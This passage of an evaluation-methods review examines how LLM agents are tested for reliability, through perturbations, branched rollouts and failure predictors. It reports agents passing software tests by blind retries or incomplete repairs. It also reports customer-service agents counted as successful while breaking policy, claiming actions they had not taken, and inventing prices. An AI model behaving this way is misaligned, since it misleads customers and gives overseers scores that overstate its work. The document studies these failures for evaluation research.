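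Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 per cent with the original wording to 88.1 per cent with the stronger rewording, and to 84.0 per cent when faults were added. The size of the combined effect is uncertain because Gupta describes the 96.9 per cent both as the rate for single runs and as the rate of passing twice in a row. The figure also matches 155 of 160 runs, and the design has 160 runs with the original wording only if half of them contained faults, so the starting rate may already include runs with faults.

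Two agent designs in the study were nearly tied. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent criticises its own failures. With Gemini, ReAct passed 97.5 per cent of runs with the original wording and Reflexion passed 96.3 per cent. Under the stronger rewording, they passed 90.0 and 86.3 per cent. Gupta concludes that simpler designs hold up better under stress, but the two designs differ by only one run before the rewording and three after it, which is within the range of chance. So is the difference in fault recovery, where ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52.

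### Lucky passes in software repair

The third approach is to leave the task unchanged and inspect how the agent passed it. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that repair faults in real software, using eight models in the same scaffold. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, counts a repair as a success if the program then passes a set of tests.

The method labels each step of a run as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It then takes several other successful runs of the same task, usually five, and merges them into a branching map of known solutions. A run's quality score compares it with this map:

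quality = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages completed + 0.12 × order of stages + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 100. Coverage is the share of steps on the best-matching known path that the agent also took. Stages completed and order of stages compare the agent's phases of work with those on the map, and alignment measures whether it took matching steps in roughly the same order. Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Coherence is the share of changes between phases that move the work forward, multiplied by the share of transitions that are not blind retries. An agent with six forward moves, two backward moves and one blind retry among ten transitions scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68 points.

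Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run "lucky" if its quality score is below 47. They took this cut-off from a pilot sample, where it best separated passes from failures on a closely related score, so a lucky pass is roughly one with a quality score more typical of a failure. Of 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks, 122 (10.7 per cent) were lucky.

| Kind of lucky pass | Runs | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
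| Short repair with no check afterwards | 19 | 34,000 |
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 857,000 |
| Incomplete repair | 41 | 162,000 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 1,377,000 |
| Valid but unusual solution | 15 | 233,000 |

The last group shows a weakness of the method. These runs scored badly because the map didn't contain their solution, and without them the share falls to 9.4 per cent. The result also depends on which runs are used to build the map. When the researchers rebuilt the maps without runs by the model under test, they counted 8.3 per cent as lucky.

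The share of passes that were lucky ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for GPT-4.1, but those two models also have very different pass rates, 87.9 and 59.9 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex have closer pass rates, at 42.9 and 45.9 per cent. Eight of Gemini's 105 passes were lucky, compared with 17 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 111, a borderline difference that could be due to chance.

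### Successes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for a more serious defect in τ-bench, which mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state. They call a run a corrupt success if it passes that test but fails any of six further checks:

- the agent's actions follow the company's policy
- its statements about the policy are true
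- it has done what it says it has done
- it reports prices, dates and other data correctly
- it respects the customer's stated wishes
- it answers the customer's questions

A run has to pass all six, so one failure cancels the success. A language model, GPT-5, made the judgements. The researchers tested GPT-5 itself and two other models, with four runs per task:

| Model and type of task | Success rate | With the six checks | All four runs pass | With the six checks |
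|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes were corrupt. The checks reverse the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on retail tasks. On airline tasks, both models passed 62 per cent of tasks at least once in four runs, but with the checks Kimi's figure drops to 52 per cent and Mistral's to 22. Mistral often invented prices and flight details or miscalculated refunds.

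The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks and agreed with the judge in about 94 to 95 per cent of them, so false alarms were rare. This agreement rate does not measure how many violations the judge missed, and a judge may be lenient towards a copy of itself. The counts are also consistent with four runs of all 50 airline tasks, including 24 that Rabanser and colleagues had dropped because an earlier review found errors in them. Cao and colleagues also found that the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried out the action and passed by accident.

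The six checks treat all violations as equally bad. An agent loses credit for a successful task whether it misstates a minor rule or makes a forbidden refund. The gated figures therefore reflect a strict standard, and a company that cared only about serious violations would see smaller drops.

### Does a poor process predict later failure?

A corrupt success often does harm in the run itself. A false refund amount misleads the customer even if the agent never fails again. As with the two database plans, a better grader would be enough to break a tie between two such agents.

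A lucky pass is different because the repair passes the tests. Its poor process matters for reliability only if it makes failure more likely next time or under worse conditions. Sahoo and colleagues show that a score built from the same kind of signals separates passing from failing runs fairly well, with a random pass outscoring a random failure about 77 per cent of the time. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites similar work, which found that longer and more variable runs often end in failure. Both findings relate a run's process to the result of that same run. A stuck agent will wander and retry *because* it is failing, so we can't infer from these findings whether a messy success makes failure more likely on the next attempt.

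Across the 47 software tasks, the average quality of the passing runs had no correlation with the share of runs that failed. This hints that messy passes may not be a warning of failure, since if they were, we might expect more of them on tasks that agents often fail. The comparison is crude because each task has its own map and the models pass different tasks. Across the eight models, a higher pass rate is only weakly associated with a smaller share of lucky passes (a rank correlation of about 0.26).

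Retries could be a sign of fragility or of robustness. An agent that finds a repair by trying things until the tests pass depends on tests it can run quickly and repeatedly, and it could do damage where actions can't be undone. But agents also retry to recover from a tool that times out, so a score that penalises retries may penalise some of the behaviour that makes an agent robust.

The published data would allow a better test, because they contain nearly five runs per model and task on average. A researcher could take one passing run from each model on a task and check whether the models with lucky passes fail more of their remaining runs. Repeating the tasks with perturbed tools would be better still. Sahoo and colleagues propose a different experiment, training one model on high-quality passes and comparing it with one trained on random passes, but they haven't run it. Cao and colleagues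 don't test whether corrupt successes predict later failures either. So far, nobody has shown that a poor process predicts failure, though it is a reason to inspect an agent more closely.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Repeated runs can show which tasks an agent passes only sometimes, and perturbed runs can show which inputs it depends on, but neither identifies the action that caused a failure. In the acquisition task, deleting the buyer's multiple led to the wrong answer, but the agent also searched the slide deck too narrowly and dismissed a hint in the request that the multiple mattered. Comparing the clean and perturbed runs doesn't show which of these decisions the agent needed to change to get the right answer. A single pair of runs can also differ by chance, even if the perturbation had no effect.

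Reading the records is of limited help. Xu and colleagues read 30 cases where DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the clean task and failed the perturbed one. In 27 of them the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and in 13 its first visible error was to accept and use a corrupted value. But they read only failures, not runs in which the agent missed the problem and still succeeded, or noticed it and recovered. The share of unnoticed errors among failures therefore doesn't show how much noticing would have helped.

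The map of known solutions in the software study shows where a run leaves every known path. A failed run may have gone wrong there, although the 15 unusual but valid solutions also left the known paths. To find out whether a particular action lowers the chance of success, a tester has to restart the agent from that step and let it try the alternatives.

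## Testing single agent actions by restarting from the same state

A chess engine compares two moves by searching the positions they lead to. A tester can do something similar with an agent by restarting it many times from the same saved state, with action A in some runs and action B in others. These runs are called branched rollouts. The fraction of runs with action A that pass estimates how good A is for that agent.

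### Clean and perturbed continuations

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent until it reaches the decision, and save the state.
2. Restore the state, force action A, let the agent finish, and grade the result. Repeat this many times.
3. Do the same with action B.
4. Repeat both sets of runs with a disturbance after the action, such as a failing tool or one of *AgentPerturb*'s changes to the agent's inputs.

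An action's fragility is then the difference between two success rates:

fragility of A = success rate in clean continuations after A − success rate in perturbed continuations after A

With invented figures, the two database plans might come out like this:

| Plan | Clean | With one wrong command | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the live database | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| Edit a copy, then switch | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

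The tester has to apply the same disturbance rule after both actions, which is awkward when the plans differ in length. Suppose the direct plan takes 5 commands and the copy plan takes 20. If each command has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong, the direct plan meets at least one fault in about 10 per cent of runs, and the copy plan in about 33 per cent. The tester could instead inject exactly one fault per run, which isolates how well each plan withstands a fault. The per-command rate is closer to real use, where a longer plan has more chances to go wrong.

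### What the tester has to restore

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, divide an agent's situation into three parts: the environment, which includes files, databases and services; the internal state of the running programs, such as open files and their place in any sequence of random numbers; and the agent's history, meaning the conversation and tool results it has seen so far. A fair restart has to restore all three.

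To return to the same state, some researchers save a snapshot of the environment, and others repeat the recorded commands in a fresh copy. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) repeated 11,702 commands in 708 branches of software-repair runs, and 99.99 per cent returned the same success or error code as before. This suggests that repeating commands is reliable, although matching codes don't prove that every file matched.

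A snapshot can be incomplete even when every copy restored from it behaves the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states in an environment where tools fail at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshot had left out the position in the random sequence that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that as well, all 24 states matched the original run. They want anyone who uses restarts to report how often restored runs match the original, and they found no such report for any of the earlier methods they reviewed.

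A tester can compare success rates as long as each event in a restored run has the same probability as in the original, even if the run doesn't repeat exactly. In the 24-state test, the final grade never changed, even where the runs differed. But if every copy starts from the same random seed, 200 continuations all draw the same sequence of tool failures, and the tester learns little about any other sequence.

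Real software adds more obstacles, such as tests whose results depend on timing, web services that change, and programs that race to write the same file. To handle these in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each task's known solution three times and dropped the tasks with inconsistent results, which removed 6.8 per cent of one collection and 9.4 per cent of another. They also froze the software index that tasks install from and replayed recorded website responses.

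Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that restoring a state cannot undo a tool request already sent, and that the restarted agent may receive permission for the same action twice. An agent that has paid a refund could pay it again, so tests of such actions need simulated services.

A restart has to restore the agent's conversation as well as its files. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let agents keep some lessons from an abandoned attempt, but warn that notes about its state may be false after the restart. Keeping lessons may help an agent finish its work, but it spoils a comparison of two actions, because an agent with information about how another branch ended no longer starts from the same state.

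Two continuations from the same state may still differ because the model may act differently each time. Gonuguntla turned off the randomness in word choice and restarted two models, each from its own earlier runs. One model departed from its original actions in more than 90 per cent of restarts and the other in about half. The models ran with different compression formats, which may explain the difference. A tester therefore needs control runs that repeat the original set-up, to measure how much runs differ when nothing has changed.

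### Software repair: one alternative per decision

Li and colleagues use branched rollouts to train agents that repair software. From each run they pick up to four decisions, favouring those where the model was uncertain and the action changed something. They restore the state before each decision, draw a different action from the same model, and let the model finish. The software's tests grade both runs, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0:

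credit for the original action = result of the original run − result of the alternative run

In one example, an agent repairing a validation routine mistyped an error message and failed. A slightly different edit from the same state had the right wording and passed, so the original edit received a credit of −1.

One pair of runs gives very little information about one decision. Suppose the original action succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the alternative 80 per cent. The credit is then +1 in 18 per cent of pairs, 0 in 74 per cent, and −1, which favours the worse action, in 8 per cent. This is tolerable in training because the noise averages out over up to 96,000 alternative runs.

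The method seems to work on average. A model trained this way solved 41.7 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model trained for the same number of hours on the same machine, but using only the result of each whole run, solved 36.7 per cent. The alternative runs took 133 of the 321 GPU-hours. In a smaller experiment, the advantage disappeared when restoring and replaying took four times as much compute. All the continuations were clean, so the study measured only the first part of fragility.

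### Errors that an agent can still repair

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, measured how much a mistake costs. In their experiment a small model works through competition mathematics problems by choosing from a list of possible steps. When it makes an error, a larger model takes over in two sets of runs with the same remaining budget. In one it continues from the error, and in the other it goes back to the point before the error. The success rates determine a label:

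| Label | Success after continuing | Success after going back | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | At least 50% | Any | 65 |
| Irreversible but avoidable | At most 25% | At least 50% | 34 |
| Ambiguous | All other cases | | 101 |

The success rate after going back minus the success rate after continuing estimates how much the error lowered the chance of success. The earlier formula for a player who slips multiplies this difference by the slip rate. For the irreversible errors, the difference averaged 1.000, so in all 34 states every continuation failed and every run that went back succeeded. The thresholds allow much smaller differences, so a split this clean suggests that each state had few runs, or runs that were nearly identical.

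For the recoverable errors, continuing did better than going back by 0.185 on average. The researchers chose these states because continuing had succeeded, so lucky runs inflate the figure, and it doesn't mean that the errors helped. A recoverable error can still do harm. If the larger model succeeds half the time after continuing and every time after going back, the error has halved its chances but still counts as recoverable.

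Jiang and colleagues also checked whether a signal that needed less computation could replace the branched runs. They tested how much the two models disagreed about a step, but on this sample it identified recoverable errors somewhat worse than guessing. The labels also apply to the larger model, which solved half of the 30 training problems on its own, while the small one solved a fifth. The model that made an error may be unable to repair it even if the larger model can. The study measures the harm done by errors that occurred, and it added no disturbances to the continuations.

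### Failed runs on a desktop computer

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They took tasks that one agent had failed and had a language model mark the step where each run went wrong. The agent then got five new attempts from each of four points: the beginning, the step before the error, a randomly chosen earlier step, and a step that a language model recommended. With only one or two attempts, restarting from any of the later points worked better than starting over, so much of the work before the error was evidently worth keeping. The gap shrank with more attempts.

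Outside a test, there may be no one to restore the computer, so the researchers also tested whether agents can return it to an earlier state themselves. They used successful runs that succeeded again whenever the recorded actions were repeated. At a chosen point in each run, they changed the computer's state, and the agent had to undo the change. Screenshots can miss differences such as a changed settings file, so the researchers compared the screens and also repeated the rest of the original actions to check that the task still succeeded.

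Agents seldom returned to the target state on their own. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Giving agents the target state and telling them to restore it raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. It is unclear whether adding recovery attempts helps agents complete whole tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 38.8 to 41.6 per cent and EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9 to 51.6 per cent, but each set-up was run only twice, so both changes could be due to chance.

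These experiments show how agents fare after an error. They don't measure how fragile an action is, because the starting runs always succeeded when undisturbed, and nobody compared two actions under the same disturbance.

### Continuing or refreshing after a bad observation

Of the four designs, only the one in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains both parts of fragility. Its agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through a task, the researchers leave the simulated house unchanged and give the agent an observation that is correct, out of date by one or two actions, or missing. The agent then either continues or refreshes, meaning it looks around again and receives the current observation.

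For an agent that always continued, success on 75 tasks was:

| What the agent saw | Success without a refresh | Fragility of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct observation | 81.3% | |
| One action out of date | 68.0% | 13.3 points |
| Two actions out of date | 60.0% | 21.3 points |
| Missing | 72.0% | 9.3 points |

An outdated observation did more harm than a missing one, much as a false tool description seemed to do more harm than a missing tool in *AgentPerturb*.

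The study also shows which choice is more fragile. Xiao and colleagues report how much refreshing gains when the observation is outdated and how much it gains when the observation is correct. Rearranging the terms gives

gain when outdated − gain when correct = fragility of continuing − fragility of refreshing

In the main set of 106 tasks, refreshing raised success by 6.6 percentage points after an observation two actions out of date and lowered it by 3.8 points after a correct one. The outdated observation therefore reduced success by 10.4 points more when the agent continued than when it refreshed (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 20.8). In a second set of 100 tasks, the difference was 4 points (−5 to 14). Continuing is plausibly more fragile than refreshing, but these results are weak evidence for it.

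After outdated observations in the main set, refreshing turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, so many more outcomes changed than the averages suggest. Some of these changes may have little to do with what the agent observed. In a separate experiment, the researchers let the agent refresh but hid the result. This empty refresh rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh had rescued. An extra step changes the text that the model reads, and that alone may change what it does next. With only one run per branch, we can't tell whether the new observation rescued a task or the agent succeeded by chance.

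In this study, the disturbance also came before the choice, so the figures show how well each option works after a disturbance has begun. To find out which action leaves an agent better prepared for a later disturbance, a tester would have to add the disturbance after the action.

### The same winner at 90 per cent and at 20 per cent

One way to compare two actions is to run each a few times from the same state, see which does better, and repeat the test to check that the same one wins. Researchers who restart agents from failed states call this check "set agreement". They split the runs from a state into two groups, find the best action or tied actions in each, and count how often the groups match.

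Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, prove that such results can't show whether the actions work. Let two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, or with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. One run of each gives:

| Result | With 0.9 and 0.8 | With 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Only B succeeds | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Both succeed | 0.72 | 0.02 |
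| Both fail | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The probabilities that A wins, that B wins and that they tie are each the same in both columns, and this holds for any number of runs. If we swap successes and failures in the first pair's results and then swap the names of the actions, the new results have success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Each round still has the same winner or is still a tie, so A's running lead doesn't change. In general, success rates (p₁, p₂) and (1 − p₂, 1 − p₁) produce the same winners with the same probabilities.

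A record of winners gives the difference between the two rates, d, which is 0.1 in both cases. It doesn't give their average, m, which is 0.85 in one case and 0.15 in the other. Both are needed to calculate the rates, since p₁ = m + d/2 and p₂ = m − d/2.

Recording only the winners can therefore hide fragility. Suppose A and B succeed at rates of 0.9 and 0.8 in clean runs and 0.2 and 0.1 in perturbed runs. Both rates have fallen by 70 percentage points, but a tester who recorded only the winners would see exactly the same pattern before and after, and might conclude that the disturbance did nothing.

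Xu and colleagues restarted three versions of GPT-5.6 from 12 failed command-line tasks and tried three responses: retrying, checking the work, and handing over to another agent. They ran each combination eight times, for a total of 864 runs. For the version called Luna, two single-run comparisons agreed on the best response 85.4 per cent of the time, although the success rate was 1.4 per cent. Whenever the comparisons agreed, all three responses had failed in both. More than half of the 864 runs failed because the model didn't follow the required protocol, so the low success rate partly reflects the set-up, but the high agreement is still misleading.

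Agreement can also fall without performance getting worse. On planning tasks, another version's agreement dropped from 40.4 to 8.3 per cent as runs per action rose from one to four, because more runs break more ties. Its success rate stayed at about 76 per cent. The researchers recommend reporting the success rates and the share of all-failure ties with any agreement figure. Doing so requires no further runs.

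### How many runs a comparison takes

The number of runs needed to tell two success rates apart is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for each action, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For 0.9 and 0.8 the bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 196. A slightly more careful formula gives 199, so a tester should plan for about 200 runs per action. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

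Showing that two actions are equal within a chosen margin takes more runs, as it does for two agents. No number of runs can establish an exact tie, as Xu and colleagues also prove, because the true success rates might differ by less than any test can detect. If both actions truly succeed 90 per cent of the time, about 620 runs of each give an 80 per cent chance of showing that they are within five percentage points. A three-point margin takes about 1,700 runs of each.

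Comparing the fragility of two actions requires four groups of runs, one clean and one perturbed for each action. Suppose actions A and B both succeed in 90 per cent of clean runs, but under perturbation A succeeds in 80 per cent and B in 70 per cent. Their fragilities are then 10 and 20 percentage points. Detecting that difference takes about 430 runs per group, or more than 1,700 for a single decision. At ten minutes a run, that is 12 days of computing, though the runs can proceed in parallel.

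Testers can save some runs by exposing both actions to the same random events, such as the same tool failures, so that luck affects both alike. This helps less once the runs diverge. Testers can also spread the runs over many decisions, as Li and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues did with one run per branch. This gives a good estimate of the average effect across decisions but almost no information about any single decision.

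### Who finishes the run

Unlike a tablebase value, which depends only on the position, a success rate from branched rollouts also depends on the agent that takes over after the action. Gonuguntla tested this by restarting software-repair runs and letting a different model continue. When the switch came early in the run, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one about three quarters of the time, compared with 6 to 35 per cent when the same model continued. Switching to the larger model turned three failures into successes, and switching to the smaller one turned two successes into failures. The result did not change in any of the 359 branches where the same model continued. These are only five cases, because the models solved at most 3 per cent of the tasks, but the larger model did better in each.

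A model's earlier run on a task is no substitute for running it from the point of the switch. Gonuguntla tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's separate run on the same task. The predictions missed all three successes and included two that didn't happen.

An action may be valuable only because of what a particular agent does next. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, removed single documents from what a search agent had read and ran it again from that step. One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that named Linda Lingle didn't mention a party, but it gave the agent a name to search for next. An agent that already knew the name would not have needed the passage. The researchers therefore define a document's usefulness for one agent at one step and don't claim that it carries over to another.

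The agent that finishes the runs can also be too strong or too weak to show a difference between actions. Every action scores close to 100 per cent if the agent can complete the task from anywhere, and close to zero if it nearly always fails. Similarly, an engine's results don't show that a position is fragile if holding it takes a series of only moves, each the single move that works, and the engine never misses one. To measure how fragile an action is for a particular agent, that agent has to finish the runs, with the tools and settings it will have in use.

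## Which engine measures carry over to language-model agents

Branched rollouts give an agent's actions success rates that can stand in for an engine's evaluations. Most of the engine measures then have a counterpart for agents, though the cost of calculating them varies enormously:

| Engine measure | Agent counterpart | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Blunder potential | Share of plausible next actions that lower later success | A list of plausible actions and a success rate after each |
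| Gap | Success rate after the best action minus that after the second best | Many runs after each of the two actions |
| Win–draw–loss estimate | Separate probabilities of success, harmless failure and harmful failure | A grader that detects harm, and enough runs to catch rare cases |
| Swing | Change in an action's rating as the model gets more reasoning or checking | Ratings at several levels of effort, and evidence that effort improves them |
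| Entropy | Spread of the model's own action choices | Repeated samples, or the model's probabilities |

### Blunder potential and the gap

Chess has a list of legal moves, but an agent can write any command. A tester therefore has to sample the agent's next action, say 50 times from one state, group the actions that have the same effect, and let the agent finish many runs from each group. Then

blunder share = sampled actions that lower later success by at least m points / all sampled actions

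where the tester chooses the margin m and measures the drop from the best action.

The share of an agent's sampled actions that are blunders is more informative than blunder potential, the chess measure it is based on, which counts every legal move equally. Sampled actions turn up as often as the agent would choose them, so their blunder share estimates how often the agent would blunder. However, at about 200 runs per action, a state with ten distinct actions takes 2,000 runs.

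In simple simulators, a program can replace most of those runs. In *PIVOT*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act on images in grid puzzles, navigation and robot tasks, where a program can check whether the goal is still within reach. They define the pivot step as the first action after which the agent can't reach the goal in its remaining turns, which is close to a tablebase's definition of a blunder. They restarted failed runs just before the pivot step, and one new attempt scored higher than the original in 3.3 to 56.6 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Restarting one step later helped less on four of the five tasks, and on one robot task the figure fell from 17.7 to 8.3 per cent.

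A higher score doesn't always mean success. The pivot may also come long after the real mistake. In one navigation run, the pivot came with one turn left, after the agent had wasted earlier turns.

Measuring the gap requires success rates for only two actions, but the tester has to find the best two first, and luck inflates the result. If five actions all succeed 80 per cent of the time and the tester runs each 20 times, the best observed rate will exceed the second best by about five percentage points on average. Estimating the gap from fresh runs of the two leading actions removes this bias. A trained model could replace some of the runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, which continues a mathematical solution many times from each step and uses the success rates to train a model that scores steps.

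The gap is in one respect easier to interpret for agents. Right after a chess move, it describes the opponent's decision, but after an agent acts, the same agent makes the next decision. A large gap at that decision is always a danger to an agent that sometimes misses the best action.

### Three outcomes instead of two

Suppose two actions each succeed 90 per cent of the time, but the first action's failures are all harmless, while half of the second's destroy data. Their success rates are identical, but estimating the chances of success, harmless failure and harmful failure separately gives 90–10–0 for the first and 90–5–5 for the second. Corrupt successes, meaning runs that pass the grader but do serious harm, should count as harmful failures.

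Rabanser and colleagues' safety score accounts for harm, but it describes an agent over a whole benchmark. A forecast for a single action, like Leela's for a single position, requires counting how often each of the three outcomes follows that action. When harm is rare, this takes many runs, because even 100 runs without harm are compatible with a true rate of 3 per cent.

The chess formula for sharpness doesn't carry over well to agents. Its simple form, wins × losses / draws, would become success × harm / harmless failure. An action with a 98% chance of success, 1% of harmless failure and 1% of harm would score 0.98, while one with chances of 60%, 20% and 20% would score 0.60. The second action would look safer even though it does harm twenty times as often. Reporting the three probabilities is better.

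### Swing and entropy

To measure swing, a tester could have the model rate an action immediately, then after long reasoning, then after a trial run on test data. An action whose rating falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.3 is a trap, like a chess move that looks good until the engine searches deeply enough.

A deeper engine search usually gives a better evaluation, but more reasoning by a language model may not. Lin and colleagues treat models' inability to reliably identify their own errors as a known limitation. The tester would have to check whether the model's later ratings agree better with branched runs than its early ones do. Checks that bring in outside information, such as running a program's tests, seem more promising than extra reasoning alone.

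*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that resembles swing. Five models stated their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70 per cent of the run in correct runs, and 6 points lower in incorrect ones. But the agents were gathering information and changing plans throughout, so these figures don't show how hard any one action was to judge.

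Entropy is the cheapest of the five measures. If the agent chooses action i with probability pᵢ,

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Park's entropy described how evenly value was spread over the best chess moves, whereas this entropy describes how evenly the agent spreads its choices. An agent that always picks the same disastrous command has an entropy of zero, while one that alternates between two equally good commands has an entropy of 1 bit with no added risk. Differently worded commands may also do the same thing, so the tester has to group actions by their consequences before counting them.

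*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) shows that entropy may reveal little about a failure's effect on an agent. The study injected tool failures into the runs of an agent with 17 possible actions. In runs without injected failures, the median entropy of the agent's action choice at the same point was about 0.007 bits, out of a possible 4.1. One kind of failure changed the most probable action in 15 of the 22 cases with enough entropy to analyse, but its effect on entropy soon disappeared. A tester would have noticed the change by recording the most probable action as well as the entropy.

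### How well the signals predict failure

Researchers usually report a predictor's accuracy as its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

In the research tasks, stated confidence at the last step reached an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, neither confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities, including entropy, exceeded 0.60, and at 90 per cent of the way all were still below 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores before the last step to changes of direction. On one web-browsing benchmark, 87 per cent of runs contained at least one such change, and early confidence often referred to a line of search that the agent later dropped. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence gave better results than interrupting runs partway.

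Even 0.85 may overstate how well the signal works, because it compares runs of different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that attempted two software tasks ten times each, solving the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, although it uses no information specific to a run and can't tell which attempts at either task will fail.

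They measured both kinds of accuracy on 80,036 software-repair runs by three older Llama models:

| What the predictor uses | AUROC, all runs together | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task and model only | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through 20 turns. Predictions from the model's internal activations early in a run were hardly better, at about 0.51. Across 17 models on another benchmark, failures were harder to predict for more capable models (rank correlation −0.66). In simulations on one set of tasks, a monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 to make early stopping worthwhile.

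A step counter can also beat the agent's stated confidence. Lin and colleagues compared the two as predictors of success:

| Task and model | Stated confidence | Step count |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Simulated household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

In the household tasks, successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the 50-step limit, so a high step count alone suggests failure. Llama's figure is below 0.5 because its confidence tended to be higher in failed runs.

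An agent's behaviour may be a better sign of failure than its confidence. *TRACER* (2026) notes that word-level confidence can stay high while an agent repeats itself or misuses a tool, and its risk score also includes repetition and mismatches between actions and results. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports an average repetition score of 0.98 at the step it identifies as the failure. But it used an anomaly score to find that step, so if the anomaly score counts repetition, the high figure is partly a result of how the step was chosen.

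*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looks for critical steps by tracing the first fault in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the labelling, and in the runs that also had a human label, it placed the fault within one step of that label 59 per cent of the time. The sample contains only failed runs, so we can't use it to estimate how often similar faults occur in successful ones, which we would need to know to use these faults as a warning.

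These accuracy figures are for failure in ordinary runs. A signal's accuracy there may not indicate how well it identifies the more fragile of two actions, such as the one that would fail if a tool broke.

### Are errors within a run independent?

The earlier calculations multiplied slip rates, which assumes that one error doesn't make another more or less likely. If two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their results have a correlation of ρ, then

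chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, both succeed in 90.3 per cent of runs when errors are independent, 91.7 per cent when their correlation is 0.3, and 95 per cent when the two steps always fail together. Positive correlation makes an error-free run more likely because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs.

Lin and colleagues checked this in the household simulation, where a planning program computes the distance to the goal and a step is wrong if it increases that distance. For Qwen, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts no wrong steps in 49.0 per cent of runs, but the actual figure was 62.2 per cent. Over 50 steps, the predicted figure was 13.9 per cent and the actual one 27.4 per cent. The figures differ partly because some games are harder than others. Within repeats of the same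 game, the correlation between a step's success and having no earlier wrong steps was only 0.035, though it rose to 0.18 and 0.40 under stricter definitions of a correct step. On chains of four unrelated questions, errors were close to independent in three of four set-ups.

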